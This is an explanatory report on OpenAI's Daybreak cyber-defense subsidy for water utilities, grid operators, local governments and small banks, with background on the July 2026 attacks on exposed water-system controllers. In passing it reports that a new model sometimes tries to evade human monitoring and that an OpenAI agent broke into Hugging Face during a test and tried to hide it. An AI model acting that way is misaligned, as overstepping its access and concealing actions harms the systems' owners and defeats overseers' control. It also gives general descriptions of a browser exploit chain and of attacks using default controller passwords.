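# OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders program

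## What OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a program to subsidize the use of its cybersecurity AI by organizations that run essential services on small security budgets. OpenAI put the program's size at $1 billion. The subsidies go first to American water and wastewater utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, and community and regional banks. OpenAI had launched the broader Daybreak program in May 2026 to give vetted defenders, meaning people whose job is to protect computer systems, access to its AI for authorized security work. By September, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval to use it, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

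Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, announced the program to about 300 security leaders at a summit in the company's headquarters, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. An earlier Axios report, *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026), described the expected audience as corporate security chiefs, including those of Fortune 100 companies. Most of the guests were therefore not the people the money is for. OpenAI held a separate gathering for utility companies that same week, its second, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Together they serve more than half of the US population, so large utilities were almost certainly among them.

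OpenAI also streamed a keynote from the summit. The registration page, *Intelligence at Work*, listed it as "The Defender's Window", the company's name for the limited time defenders have to use AI to close security gaps before attackers find them.

OpenAI also unveiled GPT-6 Astra the same day, describing it as its most capable model yet and one that sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, covered both announcements and noted that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test in July.

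### What the $1 billion covers

OpenAI pledged $1 billion of subsidized access to Daybreak's models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. Daybreak for America puts all of OpenAI's US work on essential services under one name and adds a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a membership body that helps state and local governments with cyber defense. Through the Daybreak Defense Network, OpenAI's partners build its cyber models into more than 35 products and services. OpenAI describes the network's users as enterprise defenders, so a town's water department benefits from it only if it buys from one of the partners.

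OpenAI has described the $1 billion in more than one way. At the top of the announcement, it says the sum covers access, training, technical support and partnerships. Further down, it describes "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access" and says it is "targeting it to be consumed over the next six months", which would run to early March 2027. A banner on the program's own page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, offers "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". It seems more likely that most or all of the sum is product use, because "consumed" fits credits better than partnerships, but OpenAI has given no breakdown in either place. The announcement also did not state how large the subsidy is on each dollar of use. The six months are a target, and OpenAI attached no consequence to missing it.

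Credits are prepaid or discounted use of OpenAI's own products, not cash. OpenAI's grants page lists "monetary compensation" and "API credits" as alternative forms of support. (An API lets a customer's software send work to OpenAI's models.) A utility can use credits to have a model read through its code, but not to pay an engineer or replace a twenty-year-old controller.

Credits mostly buy tokens, the small units of text, often a word or part of one, that suppliers use to measure and bill the use of an AI model. Both the customer's input and the model's output count. Security work can use many tokens because a model may have to read an entire codebase and then test one suspected flaw after another. NATO, the largest user whose consumption OpenAI has published, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

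### How one skill serves attacker and defender

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, a device or its settings that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw.

A browser flaw from the summer of 2026 shows how the three fit together. V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code in web pages, skips safety checks that it calculates are unnecessary, to make the code run faster. In one situation it wrongly skipped a check while converting values to whole numbers, which could turn an undefined value into a very large number. If a page's code then used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could treat the number as within the list and skip that check too. The code would then reach past the end of the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

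*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found this flaw with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model the company trained specifically for security work. The model also found a second flaw, which an attacker could chain to the first to escape the isolated area where V8 keeps a page's data. The researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix.

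A criminal running the same search would have done nearly all of the same work, including reading the code, noticing the missing check, and building an exploit to see whether the flaw was real. Defenders need to build exploits as much as attackers do, because scanning a large program turns up many suspected flaws and somebody has to find out which are worth an engineer's time. The criminal would have differed only at the end, by keeping the flaw secret instead of reporting it to Google.

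OpenAI acknowledged in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws also help malicious actors attack on a larger scale and with less expertise. Daybreak depends on vetting because of this overlap. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a model will also block some legitimate ones, as OpenAI said in August, because the two can look the same. So the company checks who is asking and loosens the filter for those it approves.

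Vetting works only while the developer controls the model. Companies such as OpenAI mostly restrict the strongest cyber abilities of their frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, however, so its developer cannot control who uses it or for what. Axios cited the rapid improvement of open-weight models as one reason for fears that AI-enabled attacks will arrive sooner than expected.

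### Office computers and the machines that run pumps

Google can send Chrome users a fix over the internet, but much of the equipment in an essential service is harder to fix. A water utility has ordinary office computers for billing, email and records, as well as operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. These include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that each control a machine directly. An intruder in the billing system can steal data or lock files, while one who reaches a PLC may be able to stop a pump.

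Patching also differs, because an office computer can restart overnight, whereas a controller may be running a pump that has to keep going. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI published with other organizations a week before the pledge, addresses this problem. If operators cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service, the letter advises them to protect it in other ways and verify that those protections work. One such protection would be disconnecting a controller from the internet. An AI model can help an engineer decide whether to do that, but somebody who knows the plant still has to carry it out.

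### Timeline, May to November 2026

- 11 May: OpenAI launched Daybreak, going by the company post that appears in Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*; Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* dates the launch to 12 May.
- 22 June: OpenAI released new tools and the full version of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, and in that day's post, *Daybreak* (2026), moved the emphasis from finding flaws to patching them.
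- July: An OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face during a test, an event that Brockman called "indicative of the times we are in", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face 'is indicative'*.
- 10 August: OpenAI split Daybreak into two access levels, Blue for general models with loosened safeguards and Red for specialized cyber models under stricter vetting, and enlarged its partner program in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).
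- August: Brockman published a long essay for security teams on a personal blog, which The Next Web covered in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.
- Late August: OpenAI and more than 150 other organizations called for a surge in cyber defense in their open letter.
- 3 September: OpenAI announced the $1 billion pledge and unveiled GPT-6 Astra.
- 23 September: OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine's government for the defense of civilian infrastructure, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*.
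- 17 November: OpenAI described its work with NATO and with European cyber agencies in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

On 3 September OpenAI said that it intended to extend the pledge to partner countries within weeks. Ukraine followed twenty days later, with access that the BBC reported to be free, and this looks like the promised extension. The case for counting NATO's access as part of the pledge is weaker. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, described that access as coming through Daybreak but did not mention the $1 billion, and an alliance of 32 states hardly lacks resources. NATO's usage shows that well-staffed institutions want the product, but it is little evidence of whether the pledge is reaching defenders such as a rural water district.

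Two other OpenAI commitments are easy to confuse with this one. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged a separate $1 billion in grants over a year for health research and for easing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The Grid Protectors Program, which OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, concerns electricity demand rather than hacking. Under that program, OpenAI will reduce its data centers' electricity use when the power grid is under strain (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*).

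### Three views of the pledge

OpenAI argues that defenders should act now, using AI, and that delay is the main danger. The company and its co-signatories wrote in the open letter that attacks using AI will become far more common and sophisticated within months, but that the same advances give defenders a way to fix weaknesses that have piled up for years. On this view, small utilities gain the most, because AI gives them specialist skills they could never afford to hire.

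Others would start with staff and basic repairs. Axios pointed out on the day of the announcement that many of these organizations lack workers who understand how to protect physical systems, and that more services and training won't solve all of their decades-old problems. When Daybreak launched in May, Melissa Bischoping, head of threat research at the security company Tanium, raised a related concern. She told Infosecurity Magazine that finding flaws faster "tightens the bottleneck around remediation" because the list of known problems grows while the number of people who can fix them stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges much of this in its letter, which lists weak authentication, unpatched software and bad settings among the causes, and it asks governments and AI companies for funding and hands-on help. The disagreement is largely about what to do first and whether credits can buy what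 an understaffed utility lacks.

The remaining position is distrust of the supplier, based partly on the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agent tried to hide what it had done, Reuters reported, and partly on the access the tools need. David Stuart of the data-security company Sentra warned in May that an AI agent may need access to an organization's code, its infrastructure settings and the systems that build its software, and that this access makes the agent another target for attackers. Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the software-security company Xint.io, raised a commercial objection, arguing that teams should know how many tokens an assessment uses, how often it raises a false alarm and what the price will be for a large codebase before they build their security work around one company's models. OpenAI intends its subsidy to run for six months, which postpones the question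 of price.

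## Why water utilities, power companies and local banks

OpenAI said it was starting with these sectors, "where the gap is greatest", because many of their defenders have few staff, small budgets and old, complicated systems. It gave no figures for how many utilities or banks fit this description, or for what they spend on security. The description fits small water systems especially well, and hackers had attacked dozens of them less than six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI also invited nonprofits and open-source software maintainers to apply.

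### Water systems

The United States has roughly 151,000 water plants, about a third of which serve homes year-round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Some of these year-round systems are tiny. Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, runs its own well and treatment plant. In Cavendish, Vermont, two people operate both the drinking water and the wastewater systems. One of them, Chris Hughes, told NPR it was "scary" to be "the only door" between Iranian hackers and the town's water (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Operators like Hughes also have to deal with storms, broken equipment and squirrels that chew through wires. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) quotes Jen Easterly, a former director of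 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that advises on protecting critical infrastructure: "The threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal." Many small towns have no dedicated cybersecurity staff, according to Easterly.

Much of the equipment is decades old. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told NPR that even if a utility can stop a plant for an update, the manufacturer has to certify the fix, and sometimes no fix exists. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who has 28 years in the field, runs a wastewater system without internet-connected controls because keeping them secure would take too much time, money and expertise. As a result, operators can't watch a remote pump from a desk, a convenience that led many other utilities to connect theirs.

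Small and medium-size utilities often pay outside contractors to set up their systems, and some contractors leave the factory passwords in place, so a utility may not know how exposed it is. It may not hear about new threats either, because very few utilities get warnings directly from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information. Only about 420 plants participate, from which Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that "under half a percent" of the sector is paying attention to cybersecurity. That is the share of all 151,000 plants. It rises to nearly 1% for those that serve homes year-round, and a utility can change its passwords without joining WaterISAC.

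If an attack lowers the pressure in a water system, untreated ground water can seep into the pipes, as the FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains. An attacker in a treatment plant could also make people ill or send untreated sewage into a river, Searight said. Hughes thought it might be hard to poison a water supply remotely, but after talking to security experts could imagine a hacker bursting a pipe by making the pressure swing up and down.

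An attack that changed a controller's program but left operators' screens looking normal would be the hardest for them to notice. Chemical levels could then become dangerous without setting off an alarm. CISA said on 22 July that it and the FBI had already seen Iranian hackers tamper with controllers in a way that let systems become unsafe without alerting anyone.

### Rules, and how the other sectors differ

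The EPA leads federal work on water cybersecurity and offers utilities free assessments. But the Safe Drinking Water Act does not let the agency require utilities to meet security standards, whereas the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can set such standards for the power grid. *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site RedState, made this comparison weeks before the July attacks. In 2023 the EPA tried to work around the limit by telling states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and some water industry groups sued, and the EPA withdrew the requirement.

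Some in the water industry now want security rules. The National Association of Water Companies is asking Congress to create an organization that would advise the EPA on uniform security standards. The proposed organization would follow the model of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which helps regulate the power industry. "None of us should be exempt from meeting compliance standards," the association's president, Robert Powelson, told Cybersecurity Dive.

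Meeting a standard costs money, however, and Braham's mayor, Nate George, mostly blamed states that order towns to upgrade their systems without paying for the work. Public grants are small relative to the number of plants. In August, New York's governor announced $9 million to protect water facilities across the state, for work such as risk assessments, firewalls and plans for responding to an attack.

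Power companies have a regulator with the authority to set security standards, but they rely on much of the same aging equipment as water utilities. Joe Slowik of Dataminr, a company that sells real-time intelligence, says intruders have got into several energy and water systems since shortly after the United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. A serious attack on a power company could cut off electricity, as Russian hackers did in Ukraine in a series of attacks that began in 2015.

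The 22 July warning that the FBI (2026) issued with other agencies was for organizations in government services, water and energy. Those are three of the four sectors at the top of OpenAI's list, and banks are the fourth. Examples of other American targets of Iranian hackers since February, in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (2026), include an Indiana county government, fuel tanks at gas stations and the Los Angeles metro, but no bank. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

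OpenAI's case for including community and regional banks is therefore mostly about resources, since they cannot spend as much on security as the largest banks. An attacker who got into a small bank's computers could steal customers' data or lock people out of their accounts. But banks have no pumps or valves to protect, and their weak points would mostly be in ordinary software, which suits AI that looks for flaws in code better than a pump controller does. Banks may therefore be easier to help than water utilities, even though the summer's attacks give less reason to put them first.

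### The attacks of July 2026

Hackers had been targeting American industrial controllers since the first weeks of the war, starting with PLCs from Rockwell Automation and later adding models from Schneider Electric and Siemens. Federal agencies warned about this in April and updated the warning on 22 July. The attacks on Minnesota began four days later, hitting more than 30 of the state's community water systems on 26 and 27 July.

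The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, many of which had a weak password, the factory password or no password. Often the controller was connected directly to a cellular modem, a device that links a remote site such as a pump station to the mobile phone network. Once in, the attackers changed the controller's password and its IP address, the number that other machines use to find it on a network. The new address cut the controller off from the utility's screens, and the new password locked staff out.

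The FBI and the EPA described this method in an alert on 30 July. By then, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The alert concerns two Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. Outside contractors had supplied several victims with similar network setups, so an attacker who found a weakness in one customer's setup could try it on another's. CISA (2026) warned the same day that some of the cellular modems might not appear in a utility's records, because an operator, supplier or contractor had installed them without documenting it. It said that even utilities with mature security should check their outside connections.

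The damage depended largely on what each controller did, but also on whether staff could switch to manual control. Staff lost their view of the system if the controller only monitored equipment, while a pump could stop if the controller ran it. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Others issued boil-water notices or had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. At least one organization noticed that the programs on its controllers no longer matched across several sites, and found that someone had altered them.

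In Braham, public works staff discovered early Monday that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. They concluded that hackers were responsible only after learning that at least four other Minnesota communities had been attacked. The intruders had shut down the plant's operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant, Casey (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota*. For a few hours the city asked residents to use less water and supplied them from its water tower, which usually holds enough for two days. Staff isolated the affected system, restored it from a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, the mayor said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

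Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, had more sites affected but kept its water supply running throughout. Hackers got into PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump wastewater high enough to flow onward. These controllers track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms over the city's cellular network. The city disconnected them from the network, ran the sites by hand and restored communications by Tuesday afternoon.

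Neither city needed advanced technology to recover. Braham had stored water and a usable backup, and both cities had staff who could run the equipment without the controllers.

Elsewhere the effects were mostly brief. In Clayton County, Georgia, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials told residents to boil their water. They restored service within a few hours, after tests showed the water was safe. Two New Jersey utilities temporarily could not monitor or manage devices remotely, so they switched to manual operation without interrupting service. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and a state official said all of them kept operating safely. OpenAI later offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help.

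### How many systems the attackers reached

Minnesota's count covers systems where investigators confirmed malicious activity. The state's technology agency calls these systems "impacted" but says the word does not mean every community had its water service disrupted.

CISA gave the first national figure in late August, using a broader measure that counts the systems attackers targeted, whether or not they got in. It had seen malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, according to its statement in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). CISA did not say how many of those systems were compromised.

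Some accounts of CISA's figure go beyond what CISA said. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to utilities rather than systems, and CSIS's commentary says that the attacks "impacted" 100 municipalities. Plymouth alone had 16 affected sites, so if CISA counted each site or controller separately, the number of utilities would be well below 100. A separate CSIS count, in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), found 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. These add up to 51, about half of CISA's figure.

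The number of states also grew. The FBI counted at least seven on 30 July. By 10 August there were at least a dozen, according to officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). CISA later confirmed reports of targeting in at least 12.

The attacks were serious for the utilities concerned, but there are no reports that they made anyone ill or contaminated a water supply. The FBI received reports of flooding and lost pressure, and CISA linked the attacks to boil-water notices in July. Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall so many targets at once "with operational impact". CISA said in August that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, but SecureWorld's description of them as largely attempts to scout systems and gain access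 is too mild.

### Who was responsible, and whether AI was involved

As of 27 August, the US government had not publicly blamed anyone for the July attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026). The FBI and the EPA referred only to "malicious cyber actors". In late July, unnamed officials said US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The April and 22 July warnings named Iranian-affiliated hackers but concerned earlier attacks on controllers. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, without offering evidence, while the state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran.

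Several outside experts blame Iran too. Slowik attributed the attacks to the Cyber Electronic Command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Nikita Shah, who wrote the CSIS commentary, thinks Iran is probably responsible, partly because of the choice of target. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group with links to the Revolutionary Guard, broke into controllers at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. But Shah doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the July attacks, because the war has damaged their communications and left more decisions to lower-ranking people.

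The technical evidence for Iran is suggestive but not strong, since almost any hacker could use a factory password on a controller that is open to the internet. A group calling itself APT Iran said it carried out the Minnesota attacks with CyberAv3ngers, but Shah points out that Iranian groups often exaggerate what they have done. Minnesota officials called the attacks coordinated but weren't sure that one group was behind them all. But the timing, the earlier Iranian campaign against the same kinds of device and the intelligence agencies' assessment together make Iran the most likely culprit.

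There are no reports that the attackers used AI, and neither the FBI and EPA's alert nor CISA's mentions it. The attackers' method was so simple that they had little need for AI. An investigator might not be able to tell if a hacker had used AI to search for exposed controllers, so the lack of reports doesn't rule it out. The July attacks show that water utilities were already easy to attack without AI, but they aren't evidence for OpenAI's warning about AI-enabled attacks.

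In August, five federal agencies warned of a different campaign, in which hackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools against Siemens controllers in the United States, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). The hackers were mainly scouting and testing, and the agencies had not confirmed any destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

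### The cut to MS-ISAC

Local governments had less federal help in the summer of 2026 than before. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reported that in 2025 CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC. MS-ISAC gives thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces, threat intelligence and help responding to attacks. The center warned at the time that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers, and said MS-ISAC provided services the federal government did not. The center had a financial interest in saying so, but Easterly, the former CISA director, has since called on Congress to restore the support.

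CISA replaced the agreement with grants, free tools and direct assistance. Each town now has to apply for a grant or find time to learn a tool, whereas MS-ISAC did much of its work for all its members at once. Direct assistance also needs staff, and the Trump administration cut CISA's workforce in 2025 and has reduced it further since. The grants were uncertain too. After the July attacks, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) was still asking Congress to renew the main cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments. Easterly wanted at least $3 billion for the program over several years, some of it to replace old controls at water facilities.

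Few local governments have the staff to make up the difference. In a 2024 survey, 80% of local governments that responded had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one technology or security employee, whose daily tasks leave little time to set up formal security practices. Researchers also found that 35% of local governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of state governments, and attributed the gap partly to the states' larger technology budgets.

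It is hard to tell how much the cut mattered in July. Warnings still reached some places quickly. Michigan received a federal alert on Tuesday 28 July, and reports from its communities followed soon after. WaterISAC held a call for its members, and the AWWA's Kevin Morley credited fast information sharing for the quick response. California escaped the attacks, but its emergency services office told NPR that federal cuts had weakened the threat intelligence and technical support that essential services depend on. MS-ISAC kept operating without the agreement, and OpenAI chose it as the partner for its pilot with local governments and water systems.

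## How credits, training and support reach defenders

An organization that wants the subsidy needs OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak and OpenAI credits to pay for it. Getting one does not guarantee the other. Some defenders need neither because they get the models through a training program or a security supplier.

### Who can apply, and what the form asks

OpenAI has published a priority list for the program but has not said exactly who qualifies. The list ends with "other organizations with limited security resources", and OpenAI did not define "limited". It has also published no size or budget limit, so an electric grid operator could be a rural cooperative or a company with millions of customers. The list does not name hospitals, although the announcement mentions health systems near the end. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, told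 Cybersecurity Dive that the subsidy could help get security tools to the "last mile" of health care.

Applicants start with a web form. In its introduction, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, the company asks what the organization protects and how credits could help it find, prioritize and fix vulnerabilities. Applicants also have to say whether they need Daybreak access, funding or both, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*. (The DropTimes covers Drupal, an open-source system for building websites.)

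OpenAI tells applicants not to put vulnerabilities, confidential information or sensitive security details in the form. This is sensible, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers, but it prevents applicants from fully showing how much they need help. For example, a utility that still has factory passwords on its pump controllers has to describe itself in much the same terms as one that changed them years ago.

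Filling in the form only registers an organization's interest. OpenAI says doing so does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access, partner services or a particular timeline. In early November, two months into the six-month target, OpenAI was still inviting organizations to "register their interest" on the Daybreak site.

### From approval to a working account

By late November, OpenAI had separate application routes for businesses, governments and individuals. At a business, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organization's contact to confirm that the business is genuine, and OpenAI runs its own checks. If OpenAI approves the application, it specifies which access level the organization may use, Blue or the more tightly controlled Red.

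According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the looser safeguards stay off after approval until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects. The change takes 10 to 15 minutes to take effect. Anyone using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a ChatGPT account must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. These steps are not hard for a company with an IT department, but a small utility may have nobody who has managed this kind of account before.

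A week after the pledge, OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to give Blue approval to every federal, state, local and tribal government body whose identity it can verify. These bodies pay half the standard price for usage and are exempt from the license fee, normally $15 per user per month. The offer runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Governments must still request Red separately and pay the full commercial price for it.

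A city water department should qualify for this offer as part of the city. It is less clear whether an independent water district would. A private water company or an electric cooperative would probably have to apply as a business, without the guaranteed discount, even if it were as short of money as a nearby town.

Individuals, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

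### What the credits can and cannot do

OpenAI has not published special terms for the credits in this program. Under its general *Service credit terms*, credits work only for the service they came with and expire after a year unless OpenAI says otherwise. So the six-month target is not necessarily a deadline for each recipient. Under the general terms, a bank that received credits in February 2027 would have until February 2028 to use them.

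The general rules also forbid recipients from transferring credits. A state association of rural water systems therefore could not take one large award and divide it among its members, unless OpenAI made an exception.

Approved organizations may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work, so a contractor that looks after the controllers of twenty small towns can't use its ordinary account to check them all as a service. OpenAI directs such firms to its partner program instead. The rule makes it harder for an unvetted customer to reach the models through someone else's account. But small utilities often depend on contractors, and one approval covering twenty towns would be much less work than twenty applications.

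### The MS-ISAC pilot

The pilot with MS-ISAC best suits small public bodies because it includes people to help them. OpenAI says an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on assistance. They will learn to check whether a reported flaw is real, decide which flaws to fix first and coordinate the repairs.

The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, wants the pilot to include participants of different sizes, from different regions and with different levels of security experience. Results from well-run state agencies alone would be a poor guide to how the pilot would work in a town with one IT employee. The center says participants will use OpenAI's technology in line with the center's Critical Security Controls, a list of recommended security practices. The pilot therefore includes basic measures as well as the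 search for unknown software flaws.

The partners hope to develop a method that other members can repeat. The center plans to publish lessons learned, guidance on using the tools and recommendations for other public bodies. Brian Calkin, the center's chief technology and innovation officer, said the pilot would show how AI could help organizations respond faster and focus on the most serious risks.

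The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it could not finish before early March 2027. OpenAI hopes defenders will have used the whole $1 billion by then, so most recipients would have to spend their credits before they could read the pilot's full lessons. The center could partly avoid this problem by publishing guidance during the pilot, but it has not said whether it will.

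OpenAI had also not said how many organizations the pilot's first group would include, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. It would be hard to give hands-on help to all of MS-ISAC's thousands of members at once.

### Meetings with utilities

OpenAI also holds meetings with utilities, state and local governments, community banks and others. The company says it uses the meetings to learn how these defenders work and to help them use its tools. It says it will hold more as the program expands.

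OpenAI's figure of more than half the US population refers to the people served by the utilities at its 40-state meeting in September. As Help Net Security noted, the figure "measures the utilities that came to a meeting". OpenAI did not say how many of those utilities went on to use Daybreak, or how many were small. A few dozen big power and water companies could serve far more customers than a meeting full of towns like Braham.

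OpenAI has courted large companies elsewhere too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met leaders of Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy at the annual gathering of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned power companies. Live Terminal, citing Politico, said Daybreak was presented in the discussions as a possible defense for the grid. OpenAI has good reason to talk to these companies, since an attack on one of them could affect millions of people. But they are not short of money in the way the pledge describes, and small utilities would benefit only if the large ones passed on what they learned.

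### Partners' products and open-source repairs

The Daybreak Defense Network mostly serves organizations that already buy security products or services. When OpenAI enlarged its partner program in August, its members included consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC, and suppliers such as Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. A partner might use the models to look for flaws in a customer's systems, to test whether an attacker could get in, or to help after a breach. OpenAI says access to the models stays with the partner, which agrees with the customer on the limits of the work and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

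Under this arrangement, customers don't need to apply to OpenAI or learn its tools. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, described Daybreak to IT managers as available either from OpenAI or from a participating supplier. A small utility could benefit without buying anything new if it already used a participating supplier's product or if its contractor became a partner.

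OpenAI has not said that the subsidy lowers the price of partners' products. It may cover some of their work, because the application form includes "partner services" among the things it does not guarantee. There would be little reason to mention them if no applicant could receive them. A utility with nobody to run Daybreak could benefit more from a partner's engineer paid for by OpenAI than from credits.

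OpenAI has also published the design of its Defense Factory, a system in which AI agents continuously look for flaws and prepare tested fixes for people to review. Other organizations can copy the design for free, but they would need engineers to build and run it, so it is most useful to large companies.

Open-source maintainers can get help through Patch the Planet, which OpenAI built with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check what the models find, then develop and test patches, and maintainers decide whether to accept them. Maintainers apply for the program separately from the credits, according to The DropTimes. OpenAI says it has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. A water utility could benefit without applying, since much of the software it buys contains open-source code, but only after its suppliers include the fixes and the utility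 installs them.

### The $1 million offer after the July attacks

OpenAI had made a similar but much smaller offer a few weeks earlier, providing up to $1 million in credits and assistance after the July attacks. OpenAI says teams used the support to review code and system settings, check findings, develop patches and confirm that they worked, while the water systems kept running.

This is encouraging, because keeping the water on is the hardest part of repairing such systems. But OpenAI did not name the teams, say how much of the $1 million they used or describe any flaw they fixed. The review of settings probably addressed the July attacks more directly than the patches did. Most of the confirmed attacks in Minnesota involved equipment for remotely monitoring and controlling water systems (Fortune, 2026), and the weak point was often the password. A utility fixes that by changing the password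 and closing the connection, without new code.

Michigan is the only state identified by name as having received an offer. According to a Detroit Free Press report summarized by samsearch, a site for government contractors, OpenAI offered the state $1 million in credits, along with technical help. A spokesperson for Michigan's technology department confirmed receiving the offer, which does not mean the state accepted it. It is unclear whether the $1 million was for Michigan alone or, as OpenAI's later description suggests, for all the affected states and utilities combined.

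### An illustration: a town with one technical employee

The town in this example is invented, but the steps follow OpenAI's published instructions. The town has 5,000 residents, its own wells and six pump stations, which send data to the treatment plant through cellular modems. A contractor installed the controllers twelve years ago. One technician looks after them and the town's email and billing computers.

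The technician fills in the credits form, explains what the town protects and asks for help to check its remote connections. The technician suspects that some modems still have factory passwords but leaves this out, as OpenAI instructs. Because the town owns the utility, it also applies for Daybreak as a government body. Approval for Blue should follow once OpenAI has verified the town. The credits are less certain, and without them the town would pay half the standard price. The technician then sets up the account, switches on Daybreak and runs a test request.

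Next, the town has to gather material for the model to examine, which OpenAI can't do for it. Daybreak can search source code for flaws, but the town doesn't have the source code for its controllers because the manufacturer wrote the software. It does have the settings of its modems and firewall, an old network diagram and some backup copies of the controllers' programs. The technician has to drive to all six stations to check what equipment is there, since a contractor may have added a modem without telling anyone. The town also needs permission to examine any equipment or accounts that belong to the contractor. The technician removes passwords from the files before uploading them.

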